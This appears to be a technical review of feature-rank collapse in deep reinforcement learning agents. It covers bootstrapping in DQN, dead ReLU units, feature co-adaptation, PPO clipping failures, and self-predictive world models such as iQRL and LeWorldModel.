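Most of the agents discussed here train their whole network on rewards and value errors, without a separate self-supervised loss. Researchers usually measure the rank of the last hidden layer's outputs, which they call features.

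### Falling rank under bootstrapping

Kumar and colleagues found the strongest effects in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded play. They trained DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates a value for every available action, on Atari games. They also trained agents on simulated robots and in small grid worlds, where the true values can be computed. After an initial learning period, srank fell in all three settings. On Atari, it ended at 20 to 100 out of 512, and the agents' returns (the total reward per episode) generally fell as well. Neither four times as much data nor CQL, an offline method that corrects for the mismatch between the agent's actions and the recorded ones, prevented this.

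The same happened to agents that learned while they played. Standard DQN makes one update for every four steps of play. When agents made more updates per step, their feature rank fell earlier and they scored lower, even though extra updates should extract more from the same data.

Several controls point to bootstrapping as the cause:

- When the researchers trained the network directly on the true optimal values of a grid world, its srank stayed high.
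- When they restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, the rank still fell, so damage left over from earlier rounds does not explain the drop.
- When they evaluated one fixed policy, the rank still fell, so the policy does not have to change.
- When they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns, the rewards that actually followed each step, the rank did not collapse.

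The loss of rank also made the features less useful. In the grid world, Kumar and colleagues fitted the true values with a linear function of the features. The error of this fit rose steadily during training, and by the end the features could not represent the true values at all.

### How repeated fitting could lower the rank

Kumar and colleagues explain the effect with two simplified models. In the first, each round fits its target imperfectly, and a matrix A describes how much of the target the fit captures. Let R be the vector of rewards and P the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. Starting from zero, the estimates after k rounds are

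$$Q_k=A\,(I+S+S^2+\dots+S^{k-1})\,R,\qquad S=\gamma PA$$

Suppose S is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The matrix in brackets then multiplies a direction with eigenvalue s by 1 + s + … + s^(k−1), which grows from 1 towards 1/(1 − s) as k increases. The limit is 10 for s = 0.9 and 1.11 for s = 0.1, so the first direction starts with the same weight as the second but ends up nine times as strong. Because directions with larger eigenvalues grow more, the srank of the matrix can only fall or stay the same. Kumar and colleagues prove a weaker version for a wider class of matrices, in which the srank may occasionally rise between rounds.

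This model has two limitations as an explanation of collapse. First, the sum converges, so the imbalance stops growing. Second, the matrix in brackets maps rewards to values and is not the network's feature matrix.

The second model is a linear network with at least three layers. Its large singular values change faster than its small ones, much as in Jing and colleagues' two-layer contrastive model, so every round of fitting widens the gaps between them. Kumar and colleagues represent this tendency by assuming that each round minimises the squared error plus λ times the srank. If the target is almost the same as the network's previous output, keeping the old weights gives almost no error, but a solution with a slightly lower rank and a small error can have a lower total. The next round takes that solution's output as its target and can lose rank again. Kumar and colleagues prove that the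 srank cannot rise near the final solution, where targets barely change, but their proof depends on the assumed rank penalty, which stands in for gradient descent.

### Zero rewards and vanishing features

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that explores at random can play for a very long time without a reward. The correct value estimate for such a policy is zero in every state, and a network can match it perfectly by shrinking all its features to zero. This is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of the constant solution in self-supervised learning.

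Lyle and colleagues derive the process for a network with many linear outputs whose weights stay fixed. If Φ has one row of features per state and the rewards are all zero, the features follow

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=-(I-\gamma P)\,\Phi$$

A component of the features along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue μ decays at the rate 1 − γμ. The component that is the same in every state has μ = 1, so for γ = 0.99 it decays at a rate of 0.01, while a component with μ = 0.5 decays at 0.505. At t = 10, about 90% of the first and 0.6% of the second remain. The features therefore lose the differences between states long before they vanish.

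Rewards add a term that keeps the features away from zero. Real networks also take finite steps and have fewer outputs than the model assumes, but the experiments fit its main prediction. Lyle and colleagues compared several agents on games with frequent and rare rewards, and found that feature rank (with their absolute cutoff) fell consistently only where rewards were rare. The collapse was largest for QR-DQN, which predicts a whole distribution of returns and so has many outputs that all learn to produce zero.

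Features that have shrunk to zero matter most when a reward finally arrives, because the network then has to learn something new. Lyle and colleagues call a decline in the network's ability to learn new things "capacity loss". They measure it by training a saved copy of the agent for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialised network, then recording the remaining error. Related papers use the term "loss of plasticity".

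In an experiment without an agent, a network learned 30 random labellings of 1,000 handwritten digits, one after another. Small networks fitted each new labelling worse than the last, while networks with about a million parameters improved. Atari agents became modestly worse at fitting random targets in most of the games tested, including games with frequent rewards, where feature rank showed no consistent fall. An agent can therefore lose capacity to fit new targets without losing rank.

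One training run gives the most direct evidence that collapse blocks learning. In a version of Pong without the penalty for losing a point, an agent's representation collapsed early, and the agent solved the game only after its feature rank had recovered. Collapse can therefore be reversible, but the recovery may not have caused the learning, since the first useful rewards might have caused both.

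In a wider comparison, Lyle and colleagues looked at the games in which Rainbow, an improved DQN, plays worse than humans. Agents with a low feature rank scored less than half the human average, and those with a high rank tended to score more. They conclude that sufficient rank is necessary for progress in these games but does not guarantee it.

Their remedy is InFeR (initial feature regularization), which adds k linear outputs g_i to the features and trains them to reproduce their own initial values, scaled up by β:

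$$L=\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta)-\beta\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2$$

Here θ₀ are the network's initial weights, k is 10 and β is 100. Because these outputs have to match varied, non-zero targets, the features cannot all vanish. Across 57 Atari games, InFeR improved Rainbow on average, with a large gain in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also raised the reward of Double DQN, another DQN variant, above zero in that game, even though the agent still explored at random.

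InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including *Asteroids* and *Jamesbond*. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced the slowdown, and in some games reversed it. Lyle and colleagues infer that InFeR's extra outputs had used up capacity that the smaller network needed to estimate values.

### Rank and returns across many settings

In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) reproduced the positive correlation between feature rank and returns on Atari with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features matched the best returns from the narrower experiments, and some with a high srank played badly.

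Part of the explanation is that the rank changes direction during training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in offline DQN agents with ReLU units. In the first few updates, srank drops, sometimes below 10, while the agent learns simple behaviour. It then rises as the agent learns to earn high returns. With enough further training it may collapse again, often to 1, and performance often collapses with it.

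A low rank can therefore mean that an agent has trained too little or too much. Across 12 learning rates, srank was lowest at the two extremes, because agents with the lowest rates were still in the first phase and those with the highest had already reached the third. In some games, agents never left the first phase. In *IceHockey*, most of the recorded play was close to random, and both rank and returns stayed low throughout.

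The correlation also depends on the activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 256 configurations on *Asterix*, which gives frequent rewards, and *Gravitar*, which gives few. They split the networks at the median srank. Among ReLU networks, the higher-ranked half had a mean normalised score 0.089 higher on *Asterix* and 1.146 higher on *Gravitar*. Among networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the differences were only 0.009 and 0.185. Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences treatment effects, but they sorted trained networks by rank and did not manipulate the rank itself. Another factor, such as a learning rate that kills units, could lower both rank and score.

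A higher rank can accompany worse behaviour. In the study, behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, kept a much higher srank than DQN but earned lower returns. It also lost more of its score than DQN did when the researchers shifted or rescaled the screen images.

In the other comparison, an agent trained for a while and was then frozen, and a copy of it trained on the games that the frozen agent went on to play. When the copy learned from Monte Carlo returns, which don't involve bootstrapping, its rank rose but its performance still fell, though in most games less than with Q-learning, the bootstrapped rule that DQN uses. Removing bootstrapping also preserved rank in Kumar and colleagues' control.

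Bootstrapping makes rank collapse much more likely at ordinary learning rates, but it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. In the study, networks trained by behaviour cloning, which uses no bootstrapping, also collapsed in rank at high learning rates, while bootstrapped agents with tanh units mostly avoided the late collapse.

### Dead units

A ReLU unit is dead when its output is zero for every input. It then passes no gradient back, so training cannot directly revive it. If η of a layer's D units are dead, the layer's rank is at most D − η, so a layer of 512 units with 500 dead ones has a rank of at most 12.

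Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong correlation between the number of dead units and srank at the end of training. Higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units. The researchers attribute both the low rank and the poor performance of the third phase to dead units. Few units are dead at the start of training, so the drop in rank there has another cause. On tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment, a recurrent network kept its rank with its usual tanh units, but its rank collapsed with ReLUs in their place.

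Moving targets can produce the same symptoms in supervised learning. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and shuffled the labels every 20 epochs. More units became dormant (inactive or nearly so) and the effective rank fell, whereas it rose when the labels were fixed.

Dormant units and low rank do not always occur together, though. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) trained soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions, with many updates per environment step. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, about three quarters of the value network's units were dormant, yet the effective rank was only 5 to 10% below the peak it reached after learning began. The remaining quarter evidently kept most of the feature directions.

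The measured loss of rank depends on the starting point. In 204 of the 234 runs, effective rank was highest before any training, so a fall from the overall peak includes the change from random features to learned ones, which may do no harm. The HalfCheetah agents had collapsed by the study's own criteria, but their value estimates did not diverge.

A layer's weight matrix can have full rank even when its features have collapsed, because a large negative bias makes a ReLU unit output zero without changing its other weights. For this reason, *Mind the Phase* (2026), which examines controllers for legged robots, measures weight rank and feature rank separately.

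### Similar features for consecutive steps

*DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) examines a different property, the inner product between the features of one step, φ, and those of the next, φ′. In networks trained with Q-learning on 1% of the recorded play from two Atari games, these products kept growing even after the average value estimate had levelled off. The paper calls this feature co-adaptation.

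A network with a single weight w shows why it is dangerous. Suppose the feature is 1 in the present state and 2 in the next, and the reward is 0. The estimate for the present state is w, and its target is 2γw. With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the target is 1.8, so training raises w, which raises the target again. The estimate grows without limit. The DR3 paper proves a general condition under which a linear value function cannot converge:

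$$\sum \phi\cdot\phi'\;\ge\;\frac1\gamma\sum\phi\cdot\phi$$

In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1/γ, so the estimate does not converge when γ is at least 0.5.

High rank does not prevent this. If we add a second, separate pair of states with its own weight, the present states have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the next states have (2, 0) and (0, 2). The features have rank two out of two and equal singular values, but both weights still diverge. Conversely, halving every feature divides the inner products by four but leaves srank unchanged.

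The DR3 experiments also found that bootstrapping alone did not produce high inner products. Offline SARSA, which bootstraps from the next action recorded in the data, kept them about as low as ordinary regression on observed returns did. They did not stay low in a variant that averaged its target over actions the player who generated the data might have taken. Both methods estimate the same values on average, but the variant uses value estimates for actions that never appear in the training data, so training never corrects those estimates.

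The paper traces the growth to noise in gradient descent. Near a solution, the noise favours weights that lower the quantity

$$\sum\lVert\nabla Q(s,a)\rVert^2-\gamma\sum\nabla Q(s,a)\cdot\nabla Q(s',a')$$

Supervised learning has only the first term, which favours small gradients. The second term favours similar gradients at consecutive steps, and for the last layer these gradients are the features themselves. The first term limits the second if every next action also appears in the data, but otherwise the second term is unconstrained.

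DR3 adds a penalty on Σ φ·φ′ to the loss. On 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, it raised the average score during training from 78.1 to 105.7 for CQL and from 25.9 to 60.2 for REM, which combines several value estimates. The penalty also largely prevented srank from collapsing, although it contains no term for rank. However, Kumar and colleagues warn that a higher srank may not mean a better solution.

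### PPO and the failed safety limit

The evidence so far comes mostly from value networks. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains both a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, a network that outputs the probability of each action. It collects data with the current policy, then trains on that data for several passes, or epochs. To keep the new policy close to the old one, PPO clips its loss so that raising or lowering an action's probability by more than a set fraction ε brings no further improvement in the loss. This limit is a rough form of trust region.

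Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and on four simulated robots, each with ReLU and with tanh units. The actor's feature rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot settings. Performance collapsed less often, in three of the games and three of the four robot tasks. In every case, the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation functions kept growing. Training for more epochs per batch made these inputs grow faster and the rank fall sooner.

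In the game *Phoenix*, every unit in the actor's last hidden layer eventually died. The output then depended only on the constant bias, so the actor gave nearly equal probabilities to all actions in every state. The policy's entropy, a common check that measures how randomly it chooses actions, was high. Only the policy's variation between states, which had dropped to zero, revealed the failure. The critic's rank was still high, so the critic did not drive the collapse.

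PPO's limit should prevent such sudden changes, but it applies to each state separately. Moalla and colleagues analyse a collapsed actor with one feature, two actions and two states, x and y. Suppose the feature is 1 in x and 2 in y, the first action is good in both, and its probability starts at 0.5 in each. With ε = 0.2, the loss stops rewarding increases beyond 0.6. The probability in y reaches 0.6 first and the updates for y stop, but the updates for x continue and change the same weights. By the time the probability in x reaches 0.6, the probability in y is 0.69, which is 1.38 times its starting value instead of the intended 1.2. If the feature in y were negative, each state's updates would lower the probability of the good action in the other.

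With rich features, updates for different states interfere less. The experiments fit this account. In *Phoenix*, the size of the violations was not clearly related to feature rank while the rank was healthy, but the violations became severe at single-digit ranks, roughly the number of available actions. Moalla and colleagues limit their causal claim to the region around collapse.

By then the actor could no longer recover. Its capacity loss rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed, and each new batch of data improved the objective less.

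### Experiments that change the rank

Raising the rank in an experiment gives better evidence of whether low rank hurts agents than a correlation does, provided the experiment doesn't change too much else. The rank penalty that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020 adds σ₁² − σ_d² to the loss, where σ₁ and σ_d are the largest and smallest singular values of the features. In offline training on 16 Atari games, it improved DQN in all 16, with a median gain of 74.5%, and CQL in 11, with a median gain of 14.1%. The later DR3 penalty improved CQL by 31.5% on the same measure. When the agents also played during training, the rank penalty raised Rainbow's median score by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. The rank penalty also shrinks the features along their strongest direction, so its gains may partly come from smaller features. Kumar and colleagues describe it as treating a symptom.

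Moalla and colleagues tried several changes to PPO. One, proximal feature optimization (PFO), penalises the squared difference between the old and new policies' inputs to the activation functions, which extends the trust region to the features. They also let the actor and critic share all layers except the last. In games with frequent rewards, sharing reduced the highest ranks but also made very low ranks rarer, and it improved returns in some cases. In *Gravitar*, where rewards are rare, the shared features and the agent's performance both collapsed. To check that the frequency of rewards explained the difference, they hid 90% of the rewards in *Phoenix*, and sharing became harmful there too.

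Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed the network's structure instead of its loss. A simplicial embedding divides the features into L groups of V numbers and applies a softmax within each group:

$$\tilde z_{l,v}=\frac{\exp(z_{l,v}/\tau)}{\sum_{u=1}^{V}\exp(z_{l,u}/\tau)}$$

Each group then consists of positive numbers that add up to 1, so the features can neither vanish nor grow without limit. The constant sums also remove one direction per group, so 512 features in 128 groups of four can have a centred rank of at most 384. The main tests used FastTD3, which trains an actor and a critic on many simulated robots in parallel. On humanoid robots, the actor's effective rank still increased, the critic's increased late in training, and the agents learned faster and reached higher returns. PPO also improved on 28 Atari games and on simulated robots.

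The table compares the direction of the changes in rank and in returns across these experiments.

| Study | Change | Agent and tasks | Rank | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Rank penalty | Offline DQN, Atari | Generally higher | Higher in 16 of 16 games |
| Lyle and colleagues | InFeR | Rainbow, Atari | Higher on average | Higher on average, lower in some games |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | tanh instead of ReLU | Offline DQN, Atari | Higher by about 67 | No consistent gain |
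| Gulcehre and colleagues | Strong contrastive loss | Offline DQN, Atari | Collapse prevented | Lower |
| Kumar and colleagues | DR3 | Offline CQL and REM, Atari | Collapse mostly prevented | Higher |
| Moalla and colleagues | PFO | PPO, *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame* | Higher | Collapse prevented |
| Moalla and colleagues | Shared layers | PPO, same two games | Highest ranks reduced | Higher in some cases |
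| Moalla and colleagues | Shared layers | PPO, *Gravitar* | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues | Simplicial embeddings | FastTD3, humanoid robots | Higher | Higher |

Raising the rank often raised returns, but not reliably. The changes that worked mostly helped agents that had been failing. Their benefits also depended on the type of agent. For example, simplicial embeddings gave no consistent gain in PQN, which learns only values and has no separate actor.

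Two further experiments fit this pattern but don't settle the cause. *R2R2* (2026) reports that an agent that also predicts its own representations had a higher effective rank and better returns on a humanoid running task. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared its method with DQN on a simplified version of the game *Breakout*. DQN's srank started at about 107 out of 128 and took about 40 million steps to reach 119, while the new method reached a high rank early and scored better. The study notes that this timing cannot establish causality. Even DQN's starting srank was far above the levels at which other researchers saw agents fail.

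Most of these changes altered more than the rank. Simplicial embeddings made features sparser and limited their magnitude, and PFO reduced the number of dead units. Lyle and colleagues tested the effect of extra directions more directly by adding the features of a second, randomly initialised network to Rainbow's learned features. This gave the last layer many more directions to use, but the agents performed about as well as ordinary Rainbow. InFeR's gains must therefore have come from its effect on how the earlier layers learned.

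## What happens when an agent learns by predicting its own future representations?

Most agents in the previous section trained their whole network on rewards and value errors. Rewards can be rare, and value targets move as the agent improves, so many methods add a training signal that every step of experience provides. One is latent self-prediction, the task of predicting the next representation from the current one and the action:

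$$L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\phi(e_\theta(o_t),a_t)-e_{\bar\theta}(o_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here θ and φ are the weights of the encoder and the predictor. The target weights θ̄ are either equal to θ but held constant by a stop-gradient, as in SimSiam, or an exponential moving average (EMA) of θ, as in BYOL.

In the constant solution, the encoder and the predictor always return the same vector c. This loss and its gradient are then both zero, so training would stay there. An agent with this encoder can't tell any two situations apart, and its value estimates can depend only on the action.

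Training does reach this solution when nothing opposes it. Ivashkov and colleagues trained their dot-world encoder on the prediction loss alone, without a stop-gradient, and it mapped all dot positions to practically the same point. In larger environments, encoders trained on the same loss kept some information. A linear probe explained 83% of the variance in the agent's position in Two-Room, but only 29% in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. Planning was far less successful with these encoders than with regularised ones.

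### What a stop-gradient preserves

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, studied why agents that learn by predicting their own future representations often don't collapse. Their simplified agent follows a fixed policy. Its encoder multiplies an observation x by a matrix Φ to get the representation z = Φx, and its predictor multiplies z by a matrix P to predict a future representation. They assume that the predictor learns much faster than the encoder, so that P is always the best linear predictor for the current Φ.

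Let ε = Pz − Φx′ be the prediction error, where x′ is the next observation. P is optimal when the error is uncorrelated with z. The stop-gradient leaves only the prediction side in the encoder's update, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon z^T]=0,\qquad \frac{d\Phi}{dt}=-P^T\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon x^T]$$

Multiplying the update by Φᵀ turns E[εxᵀ] into E[εzᵀ], which is zero. It follows that

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}\,\Phi^T=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi\Phi^T\big)=0$$

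The matrix ΦΦᵀ contains the inner products between the rows of Φ, which has one row for each output. If the rows start out perpendicular and of length 1, they stay that way, so the encoder keeps its initial rank.

An encoder with a single weight w shows the effect of the stop-gradient. Suppose the observation is one number with variance 1 whose correlation with its next value is 0.9. The best predictor then multiplies the current representation by p = 0.9. Ordinary gradient descent on half the squared error shrinks w at a relative rate of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, leaving 15% of it at t = 10. With the stop-gradient, the update to w is pw(0.9 − p), which is zero at p = 0.9, so w stays constant.

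The derivation doesn't use the target's weights, so it also holds for an EMA target. It also works with a separate predictor matrix for each action. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for predictors that use the action and for encoders that take a history of observations as input.

A preserved rank gives little indication of which information the encoder keeps. Tang and colleagues show that if we further assume that all states are equally common and that transitions are equally likely in both directions, the rows of Φ turn towards the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which are the features that best predict their own next values. Suppose an observation consists of two independent numbers with variance 1, whose correlations with their next values are 0.99 and 0.5. An encoder with one output will turn towards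 the first number, even if the reward depends only on the second. The constant function is also a leading eigenvector, because a constant predicts itself perfectly. An encoder with k outputs can therefore use one of them for a constant and have rank k − 1 after the mean is subtracted.

### Where the conditions fail

In a real agent, the encoder and predictor usually train together, and the data change as the policy improves. In the one-weight example, suppose the agent learns to move faster and the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.7. Until the predictor catches up, p is too large, and w shrinks at a rate of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the correlation rises instead, the lagging predictor makes w grow. The preservation result therefore holds only to the extent that the predictor keeps up. Weight decay also breaks it by shrinking all rows of Φ in proportion. The rank stays the same, but the scale of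 the representation falls towards zero.

The preserved quantity, ΦΦᵀ, is also a property of the weights, while every measurement in this report so far concerns the outputs. A row of length 1 could rotate from an input with variance 1 to an input with variance 0.0001, which would leave ΦΦᵀ unchanged but remove nearly all of the output's variance.

The result is weaker still for a deep encoder. If Φ is the last layer and x is the output of the layers below it, the same calculation applies to Φ, but it doesn't rule out the lower layers losing directions, which a full-rank Φ can't restore.

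### Self-prediction without rewards in iQRL

iQRL, the agent of Scannell and colleagues, comes close to the setting of the theory but uses ordinary deep networks. Its encoder learns only from self-prediction. The value and policy networks read the representation, but their errors don't train the encoder. The predictor rolls forward five steps, and training raises the cosine similarity between each prediction and an EMA encoder's output for the observation that followed. The inputs are the joint positions, velocities and similar readings of simulated robots, so there are no images to compress. Every encoder started with orthogonal weights and therefore with full rank.

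iQRL adds one device to this recipe, finite scalar quantisation, which rounds every output to one of a few levels:

$$\tilde v=\mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2\rfloor\tanh(v)\big)$$

With L = 5, the possible values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. An output of 0.2 becomes 0, and an output of 0.3 becomes 1. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the method passes gradients through the rounding step unchanged during the backward pass. By default, each of the 512 latent dimensions has two rounded numbers with eight levels each, so each dimension has 64 possible codes.

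Scannell and colleagues removed the quantisation on four tasks, with five random seeds each, and tracked the matrix rank of the representations. The rank stayed close to its maximum with quantisation but fell on all four tasks without it, despite the orthogonal start and the EMA target. Removing quantisation also made learning worse on three of the four tasks. The agent did not learn Dog Run at all, a simulated dog-running task with 223-dimensional observations and 38-dimensional actions.

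Many earlier agents prevent collapse by also training the representation to predict rewards. Scannell and colleagues tested whether this could replace quantisation, using at least three seeds per task. With a reward-prediction head and no quantisation, the agent's representation still lost rank and the agent performed poorly. Adding the head to the full method slightly improved performance on Dog Run and slightly reduced it on Humanoid Walk and Quadruped Run.

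Replacing the EMA target with a plain stop-gradient also hurt performance, most clearly on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent struggled to learn. Adding a projector, which greatly helps image encoders, slowed learning.

### How much Dog Run proves

The ablation shows that a self-predicting agent with a deep encoder can lose rank, and that this isn't always harmful, since one of the four tasks was unaffected. It doesn't show that losing rank caused the failure on Dog Run. Quantisation also bounds the representation, which stabilises the inputs to the value networks, and it gives the predictor a finite set of targets. Scannell and colleagues suggest that discrete representations make the dynamics of high-dimensional robots easier to learn. Either effect could explain the Dog Run result regardless of rank.

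Another of their experiments supports this caution. The rank stayed high for every number of codes they tried, but the best number differed between tasks and too many codes could slow learning, so something other than rank was affecting performance.

Rounding alone can also raise the measured rank. For example, an encoder might reduce every observation to one number t and return (t, 2t, 3t). For t = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the outputs lie on one line, so the matrix of outputs has rank 1. Rounding each entry to the nearest whole number gives (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), which form a matrix of rank 3, even though the representation still depends only on t. iQRL defines its representation as the output after rounding, so this effect may explain some of the difference in rank between the two versions.

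Quantisation does not exclude the constant solution, because the cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when every observation maps to the same codes. Scannell and colleagues therefore describe their result as empirical. A cleaner test of the role of rank would bound the outputs in both versions and control the rank with a covariance penalty.

### Other devices against the constant solution

Agents and world models also use other methods to prevent collapse, and each can still lose a different kind of information. TCRL, the method closest to iQRL, predicts rewards. TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, predicts rewards and values and also normalises its representation. DINO-WM freezes a pretrained image encoder. PLDM adds VICReg's variance and covariance terms. Sensorimotor world models, the method of Ivashkov and colleagues, predict actions.

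| Device | Penalty for a constant encoder | What the encoder may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | The variance of the reward | Anything unrelated to reward |
| Normalised representation | None | Anything, including everything |
| Frozen pretrained encoder | Does not arise, since the encoder never changes | Nothing in training, but details may be missing from the start |
| Variance and covariance terms | Close to the maximum of the variance term | Information that other varying features can replace |
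| Inverse dynamics (action prediction) | The variance of the action | Anything that single actions do not reveal |

Reward prediction does least to prevent collapse when rewards are rare. If 99% of steps give a reward of 0 and the rest give 1, a constant encoder still allows a mean squared error of only 0.0099. Even when rewards are frequent, predicting them may require only one direction in the representation, such as one that encodes a robot's forward speed. The failure of the reward head in iQRL is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

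TD-MPC2 splits the representation into groups of eight numbers and applies a softmax within each group, the same operation as the simplicial embeddings of Obando-Ceron and colleagues. This limits the scale of the representation, but an encoder that outputs 0.125 in every entry for every observation still satisfies the constraint, and its future representations are perfectly predictable. Any protection against this constant solution has to come from the reward and value losses and the stop-gradient.

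DINO-WM trains only the predictor, using features from DINOv2, an image model trained on 142 million pictures. These target features are fixed, so training can't collapse them to a constant. DINO-WM needs more computing time than LeWorldModel, the 2026 world model of Maes and colleagues, because it represents each frame with about 200 times as many tokens. It also depends on what DINOv2 learned. In Two-Room, a linear probe on its features predicted the agent's position with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.996 for encoders trained on the task. A small nonlinear probe reached 0.999, so the features do contain the position, but not in a form that a linear probe can easily use.

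PLDM has seven loss terms: prediction, variance, covariance, smoothness over time, variance within an episode, covariance within an episode, and action prediction. The term for variance within an episode matters because the ordinary variance term compares frames from different episodes. If every episode had its own background colour, an encoder could represent only the colour. Its representations would still vary across the batch, and predicting the next one would be trivial. Tuning the weights of the other six terms relative to prediction takes a lot of compute, and Maes and colleagues tried 256 configurations on Push-T. The best one set the weights for action prediction and for covariance within an episode to zero. They used the same weights for all environments, although PLDM's weights were originally tuned for each one, so the comparisons below may understate what PLDM can do.

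### Predicting the action

An inverse-dynamics model h receives the representations of two consecutive observations and predicts the action that connected them. Ivashkov and colleagues add its error to the prediction loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\rVert^2$$

With a constant encoder, h's best prediction is the average action, and its error equals the variance of the actions. The error can fall below this only if the representation responds to the action's effects. Gradients flow through both sides of the prediction term, so the method needs neither a stop-gradient nor an EMA target.

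The loss is designed to favour low-rank representations. In dot worlds with two, four and six controllable numbers, the spectrum had exactly that many significant directions out of 64. In a variant with a small triangle, the triangle always moved and turned at random, but the researchers varied which of these changes they gave the model as actions. When only the translations were given as actions, the encoder dropped the orientation, and a decoder trained afterwards on the frozen encoder drew a round blob in the right place. When the turns were given too, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. With no actions, the encoder collapsed.

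In planning tests with goals 25 steps away, the inverse-dynamics version matched a version that used SIGReg, the Gaussian regulariser from LeJEPA, on three two-dimensional tasks. On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 59% for SIGReg. The comparison favoured the inverse-dynamics version because Ivashkov and colleagues tuned λ for each environment but used one SIGReg weight throughout, and because their SIGReg version predicted from a single frame, while LeWorldModel uses three on OGBench-Cube.

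The tuning was necessary. The chosen values of λ ranged from 0.1 to 30, and the best value for Two-Room reduced planning in Reacher, a two-joint arm, to nearly random performance. Part of the reason may be that nothing in the loss fixes the size of the representation. If the encoder multiplies its outputs by 0.1, the prediction loss falls a hundredfold, and the inverse model can compensate with larger weights.

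Since the inverse model sees only one step at a time, it can also miss differences between distant places. Imagine a long corridor in which an agent moves at most one metre per step, and an encoder that returns

$$e(x)=(\cos(2\pi x/3),\ \sin(2\pi x/3))$$

for position x in metres. The angle between two consecutive representations reveals the step exactly, and rotating the first by that angle gives the second. Both losses are zero, yet positions three metres apart have the same representation. Ivashkov and colleagues observed no such folding in their environments, but they list multi-step inverse objectives as future work. They also note that their encoder, which sees one frame at a time, can't represent velocity.

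Action prediction doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps everything a robot needs. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) probed LeWorldModel's representations on OGBench-Cube for the rotation of the robot's gripper. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the true angle was at most 0.11, with or without an added inverse-dynamics loss, although that loss improved a linear readout of the gripper's velocity from 0.44 to 0.67. Training the representation to predict the robot's own sensor readings, including its joint angles and the gripper's pose, raised the correlation for rotation to between 0.94 and 0.98, but this requires sensors that measure the rotation directly.

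### LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues aimed to replace PLDM's seven terms with two. LeWorldModel's loss adds SIGReg to the prediction error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

As with inverse dynamics, gradients pass through both the prediction and the target. The encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters that turns each frame into 192 numbers. The predictor has about 10 million parameters. The transformer ends in layer normalisation, which prevents the regulariser from working well, so a small projection with batch normalisation follows it. The model trains in a few hours on a single GPU, using recorded episodes without rewards.

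To reach a goal given as an image, a planner samples 300 action sequences and uses the predictor to estimate where each one leads, making five predictions that cover 25 environment steps. It keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted final representations are closest to the goal's, samples new sequences around them, and repeats. In the tests, the goal was 25 steps away and the agent had 50 steps to reach it.

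LeWorldModel did best on Push-T and Reacher. On Push-T, it succeeded in 96% of trials, averaged over three training runs, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. DINO-WM was slightly better on OGBench-Cube, which Maes and colleagues tentatively attribute to the visual complexity of a three-dimensional scene. Both DINO-WM and PLDM beat LeWorldModel on Two-Room. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

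LeWorldModel's lead over PLDM on Push-T should not be credited entirely to its regulariser. Without dropout in the predictor, which randomly switches off units during training, LeWorldModel scored 78%, the same as PLDM. With dropout, adding an image-reconstruction loss lowered its score to 86%. It was less sensitive to λ, scoring above 80% for every value from 0.01 to 0.2, but its score fell sharply at 0.5.

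The model also needs a wide representation. Performance dropped when the representation had fewer than about 184 numbers, although five are enough to describe the scene in a Push-T frame: two for the agent's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. The Gaussian target prevents the encoder from leaving the spare directions empty, so this threshold doesn't estimate how much information the task requires.

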